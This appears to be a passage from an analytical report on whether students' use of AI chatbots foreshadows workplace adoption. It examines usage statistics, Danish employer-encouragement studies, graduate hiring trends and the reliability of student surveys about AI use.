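The growth in use since 2023 doesn't prove that student use previews wider adoption, either. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% by mid-2025. Someone who started using ChatGPT to look up facts or plan meals was not necessarily following students, and may never have asked it for anything like an essay.

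### Later evidence from the school calendar

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) provides better data on how use for schoolwork changes with the seasons. In the United States, messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and remain above 180 million a week in summer, a fall of about 60%. Activity also climbs on Sunday evenings, which fits homework better than office work.

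There is little doubt that homework use falls in summer, although the numbers come from OpenAI's own automated analysis, in a report that promotes ChatGPT for education, and a peak week is by definition unusual. The amount of homework use that remains in summer is more surprising. Some of it presumably comes from summer courses and people who study on their own. People aged 18 to 21 sent only around 30% of the messages in OpenAI's homework analysis, so most came from users of other ages, possibly including parents or teachers.

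The summer drop in American coursework messages is small compared with ChatGPT's total traffic. Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) gives a worldwide figure of 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, or about 18 billion a week. A summer loss of about 280 million American coursework messages a week would be about 1.5% of that total, and a smaller share today. The full seasonal effect must be larger, since students in other countries take holidays too, but American school holidays alone could no longer produce a fall like the one in June 2023.

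OpenAI's user counts may still partly reflect the school calendar. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users at the end of July 2026. At an event on 2 November, the company's Adam Fry put the number at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in 60 days, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*. Together, these figures imply almost no growth in August and rapid growth in September and October, when many students go back to class. But the figures are round, OpenAI has reasons to publicise them, and new products may also have brought in users that autumn.

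A much-repeated claim about the summer of 2025 rests on weaker evidence. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) reported that ChatGPT use peaked at 97.4 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models process, each about four characters long in English) on 27 May, during finals season. The daily average more than halved, from about 80 billion tokens in May to 36.7 billion in June. Readers could easily conclude that half of all ChatGPT use was schoolwork.

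The data came from OpenRouter, so they don't include students' questions to the ChatGPT app. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) describes OpenRouter as a service that sends each request to the model the user has selected, from more than 300 models and over 60 providers. Many of its customers are software developers.

Switching between models could produce the same fall without anyone using AI less. If a company that sends 40 billion tokens a day to an OpenAI model through OpenRouter moves to a rival's model, OpenRouter's daily count for OpenAI drops by 40 billion. OpenRouter's customers do change models quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open models, whose weights anyone can download, often gained substantial use within weeks of release, and that use spread across many more of them from mid-2025. These findings don't show that switching caused the drop in June.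 A fair test would require OpenRouter's total across all models or, better, ChatGPT's own records.

Giles also mentions that use fell at weekends, which would happen whether the users were students or programmers with office jobs.

### What students and workers ask for

Schoolwork made up much of early AI use outside the United States too. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sorted 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Schooling was the leading use in 66.7% of countries, even though the period included the northern summer holidays. It was more prominent in poorer countries (the rank correlation with income was −0.64), while people in richer countries used the chatbot more for leisure.

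*How People Use ChatGPT* is the largest study of what people ask for, but it leaves out many students and workers. Chatterji and colleagues excluded minors, so most school pupils are missing, and they studied only consumer plans, so work done through employers' business accounts is missing too. People aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from adults who had stated their age, but not all of them are students. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), about 23% of messages from users under 26 concerned work. The share rises with age, except among people over 65, for whom UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives 16%.

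Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up about 40% of work-related conversations in newer worldwide data from OpenAI, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses for comparison. David Deming, an economist who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, told the Harvard Gazette that most of this "writing" is work on existing text, such as summarising a document, criticising an article or cutting 1,000 words to 800; students do all of these things too.

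Another study titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) allows a direct comparison of coursework and paid work. It collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. Work made up 20.8% of the conversations and coursework 19.6%. Science, technology, engineering and maths dominated the coursework in every country. Writing and technical help made up nearly half of the work conversations, and common tasks included CVs, job applications, professional email, social media posts and programming. The researchers recruited through a website for paid online micro-tasks, and many participants were college students. They warn that office workers would use ChatGPT more for work, and for different kinds of work.

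The table sorts some common tasks by how closely the two versions match. The sorting is a rough judgement from these studies.

| Task | A student's version | A worker's version | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | Cut an essay to the word limit | Cut a report to one page | Close |
| Learning something new | How enzymes work | What a new tax rule means | Close, but the worker's mistakes cost more |
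| Programming | A class exercise | A script to tidy a spreadsheet | Close for small programs |
| Solving set problems | A mechanics question with one answer | Rare | Poor |
| Testing oneself | Practice questions before an exam | Rare, except for professional exams | Poor |
| Correspondence | Rare | A reply to an angry client | Poor, because it depends on past dealings |
| Using internal records | Almost none | The glove contract | None |

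Deming would probably find this too pessimistic. *How People Use ChatGPT* matched work messages to a US government list of job activities, and the same two, recording information and making decisions, ranked near the top in nearly every occupation. He concluded that people's use is "so general that it applies to every job". If that is right, a student who learns to question a chatbot about one subject has learned most of what an office worker needs to use one.

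However, some of this generality may come from the categories. "Making decisions and solving problems" would cover both a sales manager choosing a discount and a student doing a physics exercise, although only the manager needs to know what the customer paid last year. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar problem with OpenAI's list of topics, which grouped questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice. When they let software group the conversations without a fixed list, they found large differences between countries.

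The top rows of the table are the most promising for forecasting. If students begin to edit their essays in a new way, office workers could plausibly do the same with reports, but a surge in practice questions before exams has no obvious counterpart in an office. Job applications are hard to classify as schoolwork or office work. They ranked above homework in Gilbert's count of American searches in 2023 and were among the most common work tasks in the four-country study, but many applicants are students about to leave university.

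## The case that students matter because they become workers

Neither of the arguments so far depends on what happens to students after they leave university. The graduate-channel view does. A student who cuts essays to length with a chatbot may soon be doing the same to reports in an office, however unusual schoolwork is. The view has three premises:

1. Habits formed during study persist after graduation.
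2. Employers hire graduates who have those habits.
3. The graduates change how their colleagues work.

If this is right, the delay between student and worker adoption depends largely on how long degrees take and how quickly employers replace their staff. An American first-year student who started using ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 would typically start work in 2026.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI made the case in OpenAI's *Building an AI-Ready Workforce*, a report of February 2025 on American college students. It argues that students who use AI develop a fluency that employers want, so states where few students use it risk having a less productive workforce. In OpenAI's data, ChatGPT use among 18-to-24-year-olds was highest in California and relatively low in Wyoming and West Virginia. (The argument assumes that people work in the state where they studied. If a Wyoming graduate takes a job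 in Denver, Colorado gets the benefit.)

To show what employers want, OpenAI cites a survey in which over 70% of business leaders said that AI skills would count for more than experience when they chose between two applicants. Fortune attributes the figure to Microsoft and LinkedIn, and Microsoft sells AI tools for offices. More importantly, business leaders can say this in a survey without hiring that way, so records of whom companies hired would be better evidence.

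The evidence that habits persist is weaker. OpenAI used answers from 1,229 students around the end of 2024, while they were still studying. Three in four wanted AI training, but OpenAI had excluded "AI rejectors", meaning non-users with little or no interest in adopting AI within a year. These students were the most likely to say no, and they will look for jobs too. A proper test of whether habits persist would follow the same students into their first jobs.

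OpenAI also overstated a result on productivity. It said researchers in Chicago and Copenhagen had found that ChatGPT "halved working hours for over one-third of the job tasks" in their study. According to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*, that was the workers' estimate of what ChatGPT could do. Even among workers who thought it could halve the time for a task, 50% to 60% didn't intend to use it.

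A year later, OpenAI was more worried about the quality of students' habits. In *Ensuring AI use in education leads to opportunity* (March 2026), the company wrote that how college-age adults learn to use AI "will increasingly shape their future opportunities", but reported that even advanced student users do 90% to 99% less with ChatGPT than "power users". OpenAI decides who counts as a power user, and the comparison seems to measure usage rather than skill. Still, if most students use only the basics, they will start work knowing only those, and employers will have to teach them to manage agents.

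OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this argument. It sells ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, and the 2025 report urges governments and universities to subsidise access to the latest models. That month, the California State University system agreed to offer ChatGPT Edu to about 500,000 students and faculty. Students who learn on ChatGPT are also likely customers once they have jobs. This commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument false.

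OpenAI's guide for businesses, *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026), says of ChatGPT that people "ported it from their personal lives into their jobs" without months of training. That supports the idea that habits carry over into work, but it applies equally to a 50-year-old who first used ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

### How much graduates could add

A simple calculation puts a limit on the size of the channel. Suppose new graduates make up a share $g$ of all workers each year and replace the same number of people who leave. If a share $u_{new}$ of the graduates use AI at work, and a share $u_{old}$ of the leavers did, workplace adoption rises by

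$$\Delta A = g\,(u_{new} - u_{old})$$

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied millions of American employees using records from the payroll company ADP. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of their sample, so each of those four years of age averages less than 2.5%. This figure overstates $g$ in one respect, because many workers of that age have no degree. But the sample leaves out part-time workers and has relatively few shop and restaurant workers, so young people's true share of employment could be somewhat higher.

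New graduates would raise adoption most if all of them used AI and none of the workers leaving the workforce did. Adoption would then rise by 2.5 percentage points a year. Weekly AI use at work rose by about 6.3 points a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, so new graduates directly account for at most about 40% of the increase.

A Danish survey from late 2023, reported in Chicago Booth's article, allows a more realistic guess. Workers were 1 percentage point less likely to use ChatGPT for each extra year of age. If that held across all ages, a 23-year-old recruit would be 40 points more likely to use it than a 63-year-old about to retire. Replacing 2.5% of workers this way each year would raise use by 1 point, or about a sixth of the measured increase.

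Colleagues would have to supply the rest. On the extreme assumptions, each new graduate would need to turn 1.5 colleagues into weekly AI users, and on the Danish figures about 2.1. That is conceivable, since a new recruit in a team of eight could easily show two people how to summarise a long document. But it would have to happen for the average graduate every year, with colleagues who would not otherwise have started.

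The graduate-channel view explains the total number of weekly users less well. Someone who was 25 in mid-2026 was 21 or 22 when ChatGPT came out, so the 22-to-25 group includes nearly everyone who could have used it as an undergraduate at the usual age. By mid-2026, 39.2% of American workers used AI at work every week. Even if everyone in the 22-to-25 group did, they would account for less than 10 of those 39.2 percentage points. Roughly three-quarters of weekly users must have started some other way.

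New graduates could raise AI use far more in some workplaces than nationally. If an accounting firm fills a fifth of its posts with new graduates each year, they could raise the share of its staff who use AI by up to 20 percentage points in a single year. If graduates do bring AI into work, the effect should appear first in firms like this one, and national averages could hide it.

### What raised adoption in Danish workplaces

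In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied how AI chatbots spread at work in Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) revises that paper and adds six months of employment data, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The researchers worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations. Only about a fifth of those invited responded, but the researchers checked the sample against the population registers and used randomised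 incentives to test whether willingness to take part affected the results.

Employers turned out to matter a great deal. In the 2025 paper, 47% of workers whose employers didn't encourage chatbots had used them for work, compared with 83% of similar workers whose employers did. Daily use was 8% and 21%. The 2026 paper separates the different things that employers do:

| What the employer does | Have used chatbots at work | Use them daily |
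|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encourages use, but nothing else | 76% | 18% |
| Encourages use, provides a chatbot and trains staff | 93% | 28% |

Differences between groups were also smaller where employers encouraged chatbot use. Where employers didn't encourage it, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used chatbots. Where employers did, that gap was 5 points, and the age gap was about 40% smaller.

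These comparisons are between workplaces, and employers did not decide at random whether to encourage chatbots. Managers could have encouraged them because enthusiastic workers were already using them. However, firms' age, size, productivity and other observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, and the results held when Humlum and Vestergaard measured each employer's policy by asking the worker's colleagues.

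The 36-point difference between encouraged and other workers is a problem for the graduate-channel view, because graduate hiring adds at most 2.5 points a year and would need more than 14 years to produce it. Encouragement also narrows the age gap, which weakens the channel because recruits who use AI no more than their older colleagues can't raise the average. But the 41% who had used chatbots without any help from their employer show that people do bring them to work on their own, and younger workers were more likely to.

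There is little sign that one worker's habits quickly change another's. In an experiment that Chicago Booth describes, Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. The workers became more optimistic, but a follow-up found that they were no more likely to use it. A colleague may be more persuasive than a message from a researcher, though. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, in which workers mostly adopted it for tasks that needed no coordination with others. Colleagues have few chances to learn from someone who uses AI only for tasks she does alone, such as writing her own emails.

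### No visible effect on pay or hours

If employers valued AI skills as highly as OpenAI suggests, we might expect workers with those skills to earn more, and at first sight they do. In the 2026 paper, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users without encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more.

But these workers had earned more before ChatGPT existed. To separate the effect of chatbots from older differences, Humlum and Vestergaard compared how users' and non-users' earnings changed after November 2022 (a "difference-in-differences" method). They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The 2025 paper, with data to June 2024, rules out average effects larger than 1%. The 2026 paper, with data to December 2024, rules out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved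 more than an hour a day.

Krueger found in 1993 that people who used computers at work earned more, and he took this as evidence that computer use raised their pay. But well-paid workers tend to get new tools first, and DiNardo and Pischke later found a similar wage gap for people who used pencils at work.

One reason for the lack of an effect is that chatbots didn't save much time. Users in the 2025 paper reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, and most of them spent that time on other tasks. The data end before AI agents became common in offices, so they are a poor guide to what employers will pay for in 2027. They also mostly cover people who already had jobs, so they could miss a graduate whose AI skills win her an interview but not a higher salary.

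Humlum and Vestergaard did find one change that fits the graduate-channel view. By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more than non-users had, with the clearest effects in IT support and, to some extent, office work. Those who switched tended to move to better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. Chatbots may have helped them make the move, or people in a new occupation may find chatbots especially helpful. The finding is about workers in general, not graduates specifically.

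### Whether employers are hiring fewer graduates

The channel also depends on graduates getting jobs where they can use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by how much AI could affect their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers attribute the gap among young workers mainly to reduced hiring, because those in exposed jobs had not become more likely to leave them.

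This means fewer graduates bring their AI habits into the occupations where those habits would be most useful. It hardly changes the national calculation, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

It is much less certain that AI caused the decline. In one version of the analysis, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the difference halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. They point out that education could be part of how AI affects employment, in which case adjusting for it hides some of the effect. The divergence also began partly before ChatGPT's release, and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

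Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, found that in France too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Some young people may also have found temporary work, which would still let them bring their habits into a company.

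Other studies have found little or no effect. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to either previous summers or older graduates and young people without degrees. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the ADP figures, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a restaurant manager isn't unemployed, though she has fewer uses for what she learned about AI.

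The Danish data offer the most direct test of whether AI is responsible, because they show which workplaces encourage chatbot use. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others. Young workers' share of employment declined by 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that decline. But their data stop at the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

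### Losing a job and adopting a tool

Even if AI is reducing employment among young people, this would be a different kind of signal from student use. Employment figures reflect employers' decisions, whereas student surveys measure what people choose to do with AI. An employer may stop hiring juniors before its staff have changed how they work, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible cause of the Danish decline. The two measures could even move in opposite directions, since a 23-year-old who can't find a programming job may well use a chatbot every day to apply for other jobs.

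Heavy student use of AI might mean that older people will use it more, whereas job losses among the young might be a sign that older people will lose jobs too, as the "canaries" in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' title implies. Whether the losses spread depends on why the young are affected first. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but complements what workers learn through practice. If so, the losses could stop with the young, at least until AI can also replace what experienced workers have learned through practice.

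Reduced hiring can also distort adoption figures. Suppose 100 students graduate, 60 of whom use AI daily, and employers hire them all. The next year's 100 graduates have the same habits, but employers hire only 80 and turn away 20 who don't use AI. Daily use among new recruits rises from 60% to 75%, although graduates use AI no more than before. A survey of workers would show this as growing adoption, so researchers who want to know whether habits persist also need to follow the graduates who weren't hired.

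## How quickly students took up AI, and how far surveys can be trusted

All three views start from the premise that students took up AI quickly. Repeated surveys in the United States and Britain support this, but they measure growth more reliably than the share of students using AI at a given time. In May 2025, the College Board, which runs the SAT university admissions test, found that 84% of American high school students used generative AI for schoolwork, while the research institute RAND found that 49% used AI for homework.

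### The main surveys

Pew's autumn surveys, which go back furthest, found that 13% of American teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. Adair, Howell and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2025 McClain and colleagues asked about chatbots in general and found that 54% of teens had used one for help with schoolwork.

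British undergraduates started from a higher level. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, has published three yearly surveys. The latest, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), found that 94% of full-time undergraduates had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from 89% in the 2025 report and 53% in the 2024 one.

Two other American survey series cover 2025. In the College Board's surveys, analysed by Adair and colleagues, students' use of AI rose from 79% in January to 84% in May. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) uses RAND's panel of young people, from middle school to university. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*. K-12 Dive reports increases from 30% to 46% in middle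 schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools. Use barely changed among university students.

In November 2025, two-thirds of the teens surveyed for the University of Southern California's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway* used AI for schoolwork. In newer surveys by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI of some kind (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026) and 70% of teens used it for schoolwork (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026). The nonprofit's latest results appeared on 27 October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Three days later, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) compared them with a much higher figure from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

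| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Adair and colleagues | Autumn 2023 and 2024 | US teens | ChatGPT for schoolwork, ever | 13%, then 26% |
| Pew, McClain and colleagues | September to October 2025 | 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17 | Any chatbot for schoolwork, ever | 54% |
| HEPI, Stephenson and Armstrong | 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports | UK undergraduates (1,054 in the latest) | Generative AI for assessed work, ever | 53%, 89%, 94% |
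| College Board, Adair and colleagues | January and May 2025 | About 600 US high school students each time | Generative AI for schoolwork, even "rarely" | 79%, then 84% |
| RAND, eSchool News | May and December 2025 | US students aged 12 to 29 (over 1,000 in December) | AI for homework | 48%, then 62% |
| University of Southern California | November 2025 | 348 US teens | AI for schoolwork | About 67% |
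| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 | Any AI for any purpose, including search summaries | 86% |
| Common Sense Media | April to May 2026 | 1,017 US teens aged 13 to 17 | AI tools for schoolwork | 70% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published October 2026 | 1,211 US children aged 9 to 17 | Chatbots in free time, ever | 65% |
| JED Foundation, NPR | Published October 2026 | 5,500 US pupils aged 9 to 17 | A chatbot, ever | 90% |

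The pace in these two countries may not hold elsewhere. Adair and colleagues cite a Digital Education Council survey in which 86% of university students worldwide used AI in their studies in 2024, but a single survey can't show how quickly use grew.

### Why surveys of similar students disagree

Most of the 35-point gap in May 2025 could come from how the surveys counted students who rarely used AI. The College Board asked how frequently students used generative AI for schoolwork, and Adair and colleagues counted "rarely" as use. Only 52% to 61% of students, depending on the month, answered "sometimes" or "often", so at least 23 of May's 84 points came from students who answered "rarely". A student who has asked ChatGPT about one chemistry problem since September can truthfully choose "rarely", but might well say no if asked whether they use AI for homework. If all the students who rarely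 used AI had said no to RAND, that would explain all but 12 points or less of the gap.

Estimates also depend on which tools and uses a survey counts. In December 2025, 71% of RAND's respondents had used some AI tool for school, a category that included writing helpers such as Grammarly. The share was 62% for AI used for homework, 60% for chatbots and 53% for ChatGPT alone. These figures describe the same people in the same month, so differences in sampling can't explain the 18-point range.

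Pew's figure rose from 26% to 54%, but its question also changed from ChatGPT to any chatbot, which may account for part of the rise. If the ratio of ChatGPT users to chatbot users among Pew's teens was the same as in RAND's sample (53 to 60), about 48% of teens would have used ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2025, still almost twice the 2024 figure. This estimate is rough because RAND's sample includes adults and the question was slightly different.

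Adair and colleagues add their own figure for ChatGPT use, 69% in May 2025, to Pew's earlier 13% and 26%, and describe the growth as steep. But seven months later, RAND found only 53%. The survey behind the 69% generally produces higher numbers, so treating its result as a continuation of Pew's series makes growth look much faster than it was.

Surveys by the same organisation can give very different results within weeks. Common Sense Media's March survey gave children a long definition of AI that included Google's search summaries. Among 13-to-15-year-olds, 89% used AI and 91% of those used it for schoolwork, which makes 81% of the age group. The same calculation gives 86% for 16- and 17-year-olds, and about 83% for all teens. About six weeks later, the May survey found 70%. Its definition was shorter ("a website or app that simulates human intelligence" to do various tasks) and didn't mention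 search. Some teens who had read AI search summaries for schoolwork would probably have counted themselves as users under the March definition but not the May one. Different companies also ran the two surveys, so the definition may not explain the whole 13-point gap.

The same two surveys asked teens where they turn first for help with schoolwork. In March 2026 around 30% chose an AI chatbot, and in May only 10% chose an AI app or tool. The March question asked whom they would ask first, with answers such as a trusted adult, a friend or a chatbot. The May question asked what they usually do first when stuck, and 25% said they try to work it out themselves, while 22% said they search the internet. Both questions are valid, but they differ too much for the results to show that teens' reliance on AI fell by two-thirds that spring.

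Whether a survey counts any use or only weekly use can by itself change the result by about 30 percentage points. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's results, 77% of teens had ever used a chatbot in their free time, while 47% did so at least weekly. In the Digital Education Council's survey of university students, the figures were 86% for any use and 54% for weekly use.

Wording explains less of the 25-point gap between the two October surveys. The lower figure, 65%, covers only free time, so it misses children who use chatbots just for school. But in March, Common Sense Media had asked about chatbots without that restriction and got 67%, still 23 points below the JED Foundation's 90%. The foundation surveyed pupils in schools, and it may have reached schools where AI is unusually common, or pupils may speak more freely there than at home. Its sample of 5,500 would have a margin of error below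 one point if it were random, but a large sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix of pupils.

Few surveys of young people use samples that are close to random. The best ones draw households at random from a list of addresses and recruit them to a panel. Others use volunteers who signed up to take surveys online and may well be keener than average on new software. Common Sense Media's May survey combined 682 teens from a random panel with 335 volunteers, and statisticians weighted the volunteers to resemble the population. Even in the random part, the overall response rate was only 11.7%. The College Board didn't weight its data, though Adair and colleagues describe the respondents as broadly representative by sex, race and region.

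HEPI's biggest jump also has a sampling problem, because the university admissions service UCAS ran the 2024 poll and the research company Savanta ran the next two. HEPI counts students as users if they tick anything on a list of ways to use AI. It has added options to that list each year, and a longer list counts more students as users. The 2026 report added using AI to search the internet, which 36% of students had done, and to make visual aids or other media, which 13% had done.

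### What students won't admit

Some students hide their AI use, most obviously from their parents. In Pew's survey, 64% of teens said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teen did. The gap is wider for regular use. The University of Southern California found that 26% of teens used AI for schoolwork several times a week or daily, while 9% of teens' parents thought their child used it regularly. Surveys of parents are therefore a poor substitute for surveys of teenagers. But they don't show whether teenagers tell researchers the truth, because a teenager who never discusses homework with a parent may still be candid in an anonymous questionnaire.

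Researchers can test for dishonesty by asking respondents about other people. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but about 90% said that the average student did. The Hechinger Report describes a further survey of 98 undergraduates, in which some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. The paper's abstract concludes that the wish to look good is a key cause of underestimates. The Hechinger Report also gives the opposite explanation, that students could be overestimating how many people use ChatGPT because they see it on laptops all over campus, just as they overestimate how much others drink.

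A third explanation is that nobody is lying or mistaken. Imas told the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* podcast that the survey asked about "a representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, the typical student uses it, so everyone asked about a typical student should say yes. Honest, well-informed students could therefore produce an even larger gap than the researchers found. A question such as "How many of your ten closest classmates used AI last week?" would avoid the problem. The figures are also old, since they appear in a 2024 version of the paper.

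A list experiment is a better method. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran one with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. They split the students at random into three groups. One group read four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark or planning to attend a summer course, and reported only how many were true of them. Another group read the same four plus a statement that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. (The third group's extra statement was about intending to cheat.) Nobody had to reveal which statements applied, so a cheat could answer truthfully without being identified. The estimated share of cheats is

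$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y}_{5} - \bar{y}_{4}$$

where $\bar{y}_{5}$ is the average count among students who saw five statements and $\bar{y}_{4}$ the average among those who saw four. If the averages were 2.3 and 2.0, for example, the estimate would be 30%.

Nguyen and Goto then asked the first group directly whether they had cheated with ChatGPT. The list gave a rate almost three times as high as the direct question.

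Keeping individual answers secret makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add noise. With about 460 students in each group, and counts that typically vary by one statement in either direction, the margin of error would be around 13 points. The university also reminded students each semester that cheating could lead to expulsion. The result is good evidence that students conceal cheating, but it would be a mistake to triple every survey figure on AI use, because asking a chatbot to explain photosynthesis carries less shame and often isn't against the rules.

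Shame can't explain the high figures. If 94% of British undergraduates say they have used AI for assessed work, at most 6% are hiding it. But some of the growth could come from students becoming more willing to admit what they were already doing. Suppose 80% of students used AI for homework throughout 2025, and the share of users who admitted it rose from 60% to 78%. A survey would show use rising from 48% to 62%, as RAND's did.

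British students show signs of becoming more open about using AI. Between HEPI's last two surveys, the share put off AI by the risk of being accused of cheating fell from 53% to 42%. But in RAND's survey, the share of students who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% earlier in the year to 67%, which should have made them less willing to admit using it. Stephenson and Armstrong give another reason to doubt that shame explains HEPI's low starting figure. In 2024, the share of students who considered a use of AI acceptable was on average 16 points higher than the share who reported it. By 2026 the difference was 4 points. Students seem to have approved of these uses before they took them up, so most of the growth is probably real.

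### Using AI and relying on it

In Pew's survey, 10% of American teens did all or most of their schoolwork with help from chatbots, 21% did some of it and 23% did a little, while 45% had never used chatbots for schoolwork. So fewer than one in five of those who used chatbots for schoolwork used them for all or most of it.

We can guess from these answers how much of all schoolwork involves a chatbot. If "all or most" means 75% of a teen's work, "some" means 35% and "a little" means 10%, the average across all teens is about 17%. Lower assumptions (60%, 25% and 5%) give 12%, and higher ones (90%, 50% and 20%) give 24%. Pew didn't define these terms, so any single number rests on assumptions, but a range of an eighth to a quarter describes schoolwork in autumn 2025 much better than 54% does.

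In March 2026, 30% of 16- and 17-year-old AI users used it for schoolwork every day. That is about 28% of the age group, nearly three times Pew's 10%. Growth in use and a broader definition of AI explain part of the difference, but the two surveys also measured different things. For example, a student who checks one maths answer every evening counts as a daily user even though she does nearly all her own work.

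University students use AI more widely, but few have given up other sources. HEPI found that 8% mostly use generative AI and rarely use books, lecture notes or websites. About a third lean towards traditional sources, a slightly larger share leans towards AI, and 29% use both equally.

Students' uses of AI have also changed less than the headline figures suggest. The most common use in HEPI's survey is asking for explanations of concepts, which rose from 36% in 2024 to 58% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. Far fewer students put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, although that share grew from 3% to 8% to 12% over the same years. American teenagers may be less restrained. In Common Sense Media's May survey, 25% of those who used AI for schoolwork, or about one in six of all teens, sometimes used its answers unchanged.

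### Which students hold back

The special-case view would lead us to expect the heaviest use where students write the most essays. At St. Olaf College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, the opposite was true. According to St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28% of students had never used generative AI that school year, and only 13% used it often or very often. Non-use varied greatly by subject:

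| Field of study | Never used AI that school year |
|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary and general studies | 49% |
| Humanities | 48% |
| Fine arts | 39% |
| Social sciences | 26% |
| Natural sciences and mathematics | 21% |

A chatbot can easily draft a history essay, but that evidently isn't enough to make history students want to use it. They may have chosen the subject because they like writing, or they may think the chatbot's essay would be bad. HEPI found that only 25% of British arts and humanities students thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with about 42% of all students. Arts and humanities students were also the least likely to say that their teachers helped them develop AI skills for their careers.

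St. Olaf's figures need some caution. Only 529 students took part, 34% of those invited, so the samples for some fields must be small. The true share of non-users could be anywhere from about 10%, if every student who didn't reply had used AI, to 76%, if none of them had, though neither extreme is likely. Some users may also not have reported their use, since 89% of respondents considered it dishonest to complete tests or assignments with AI.

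Common Sense Media found that American children were about equally likely to use AI at all, whatever their household income, race or sex. In Britain, 59% of undergraduates from professional and other white-collar households had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that ChatGPT has a free version, so cost can't fully explain the gap.

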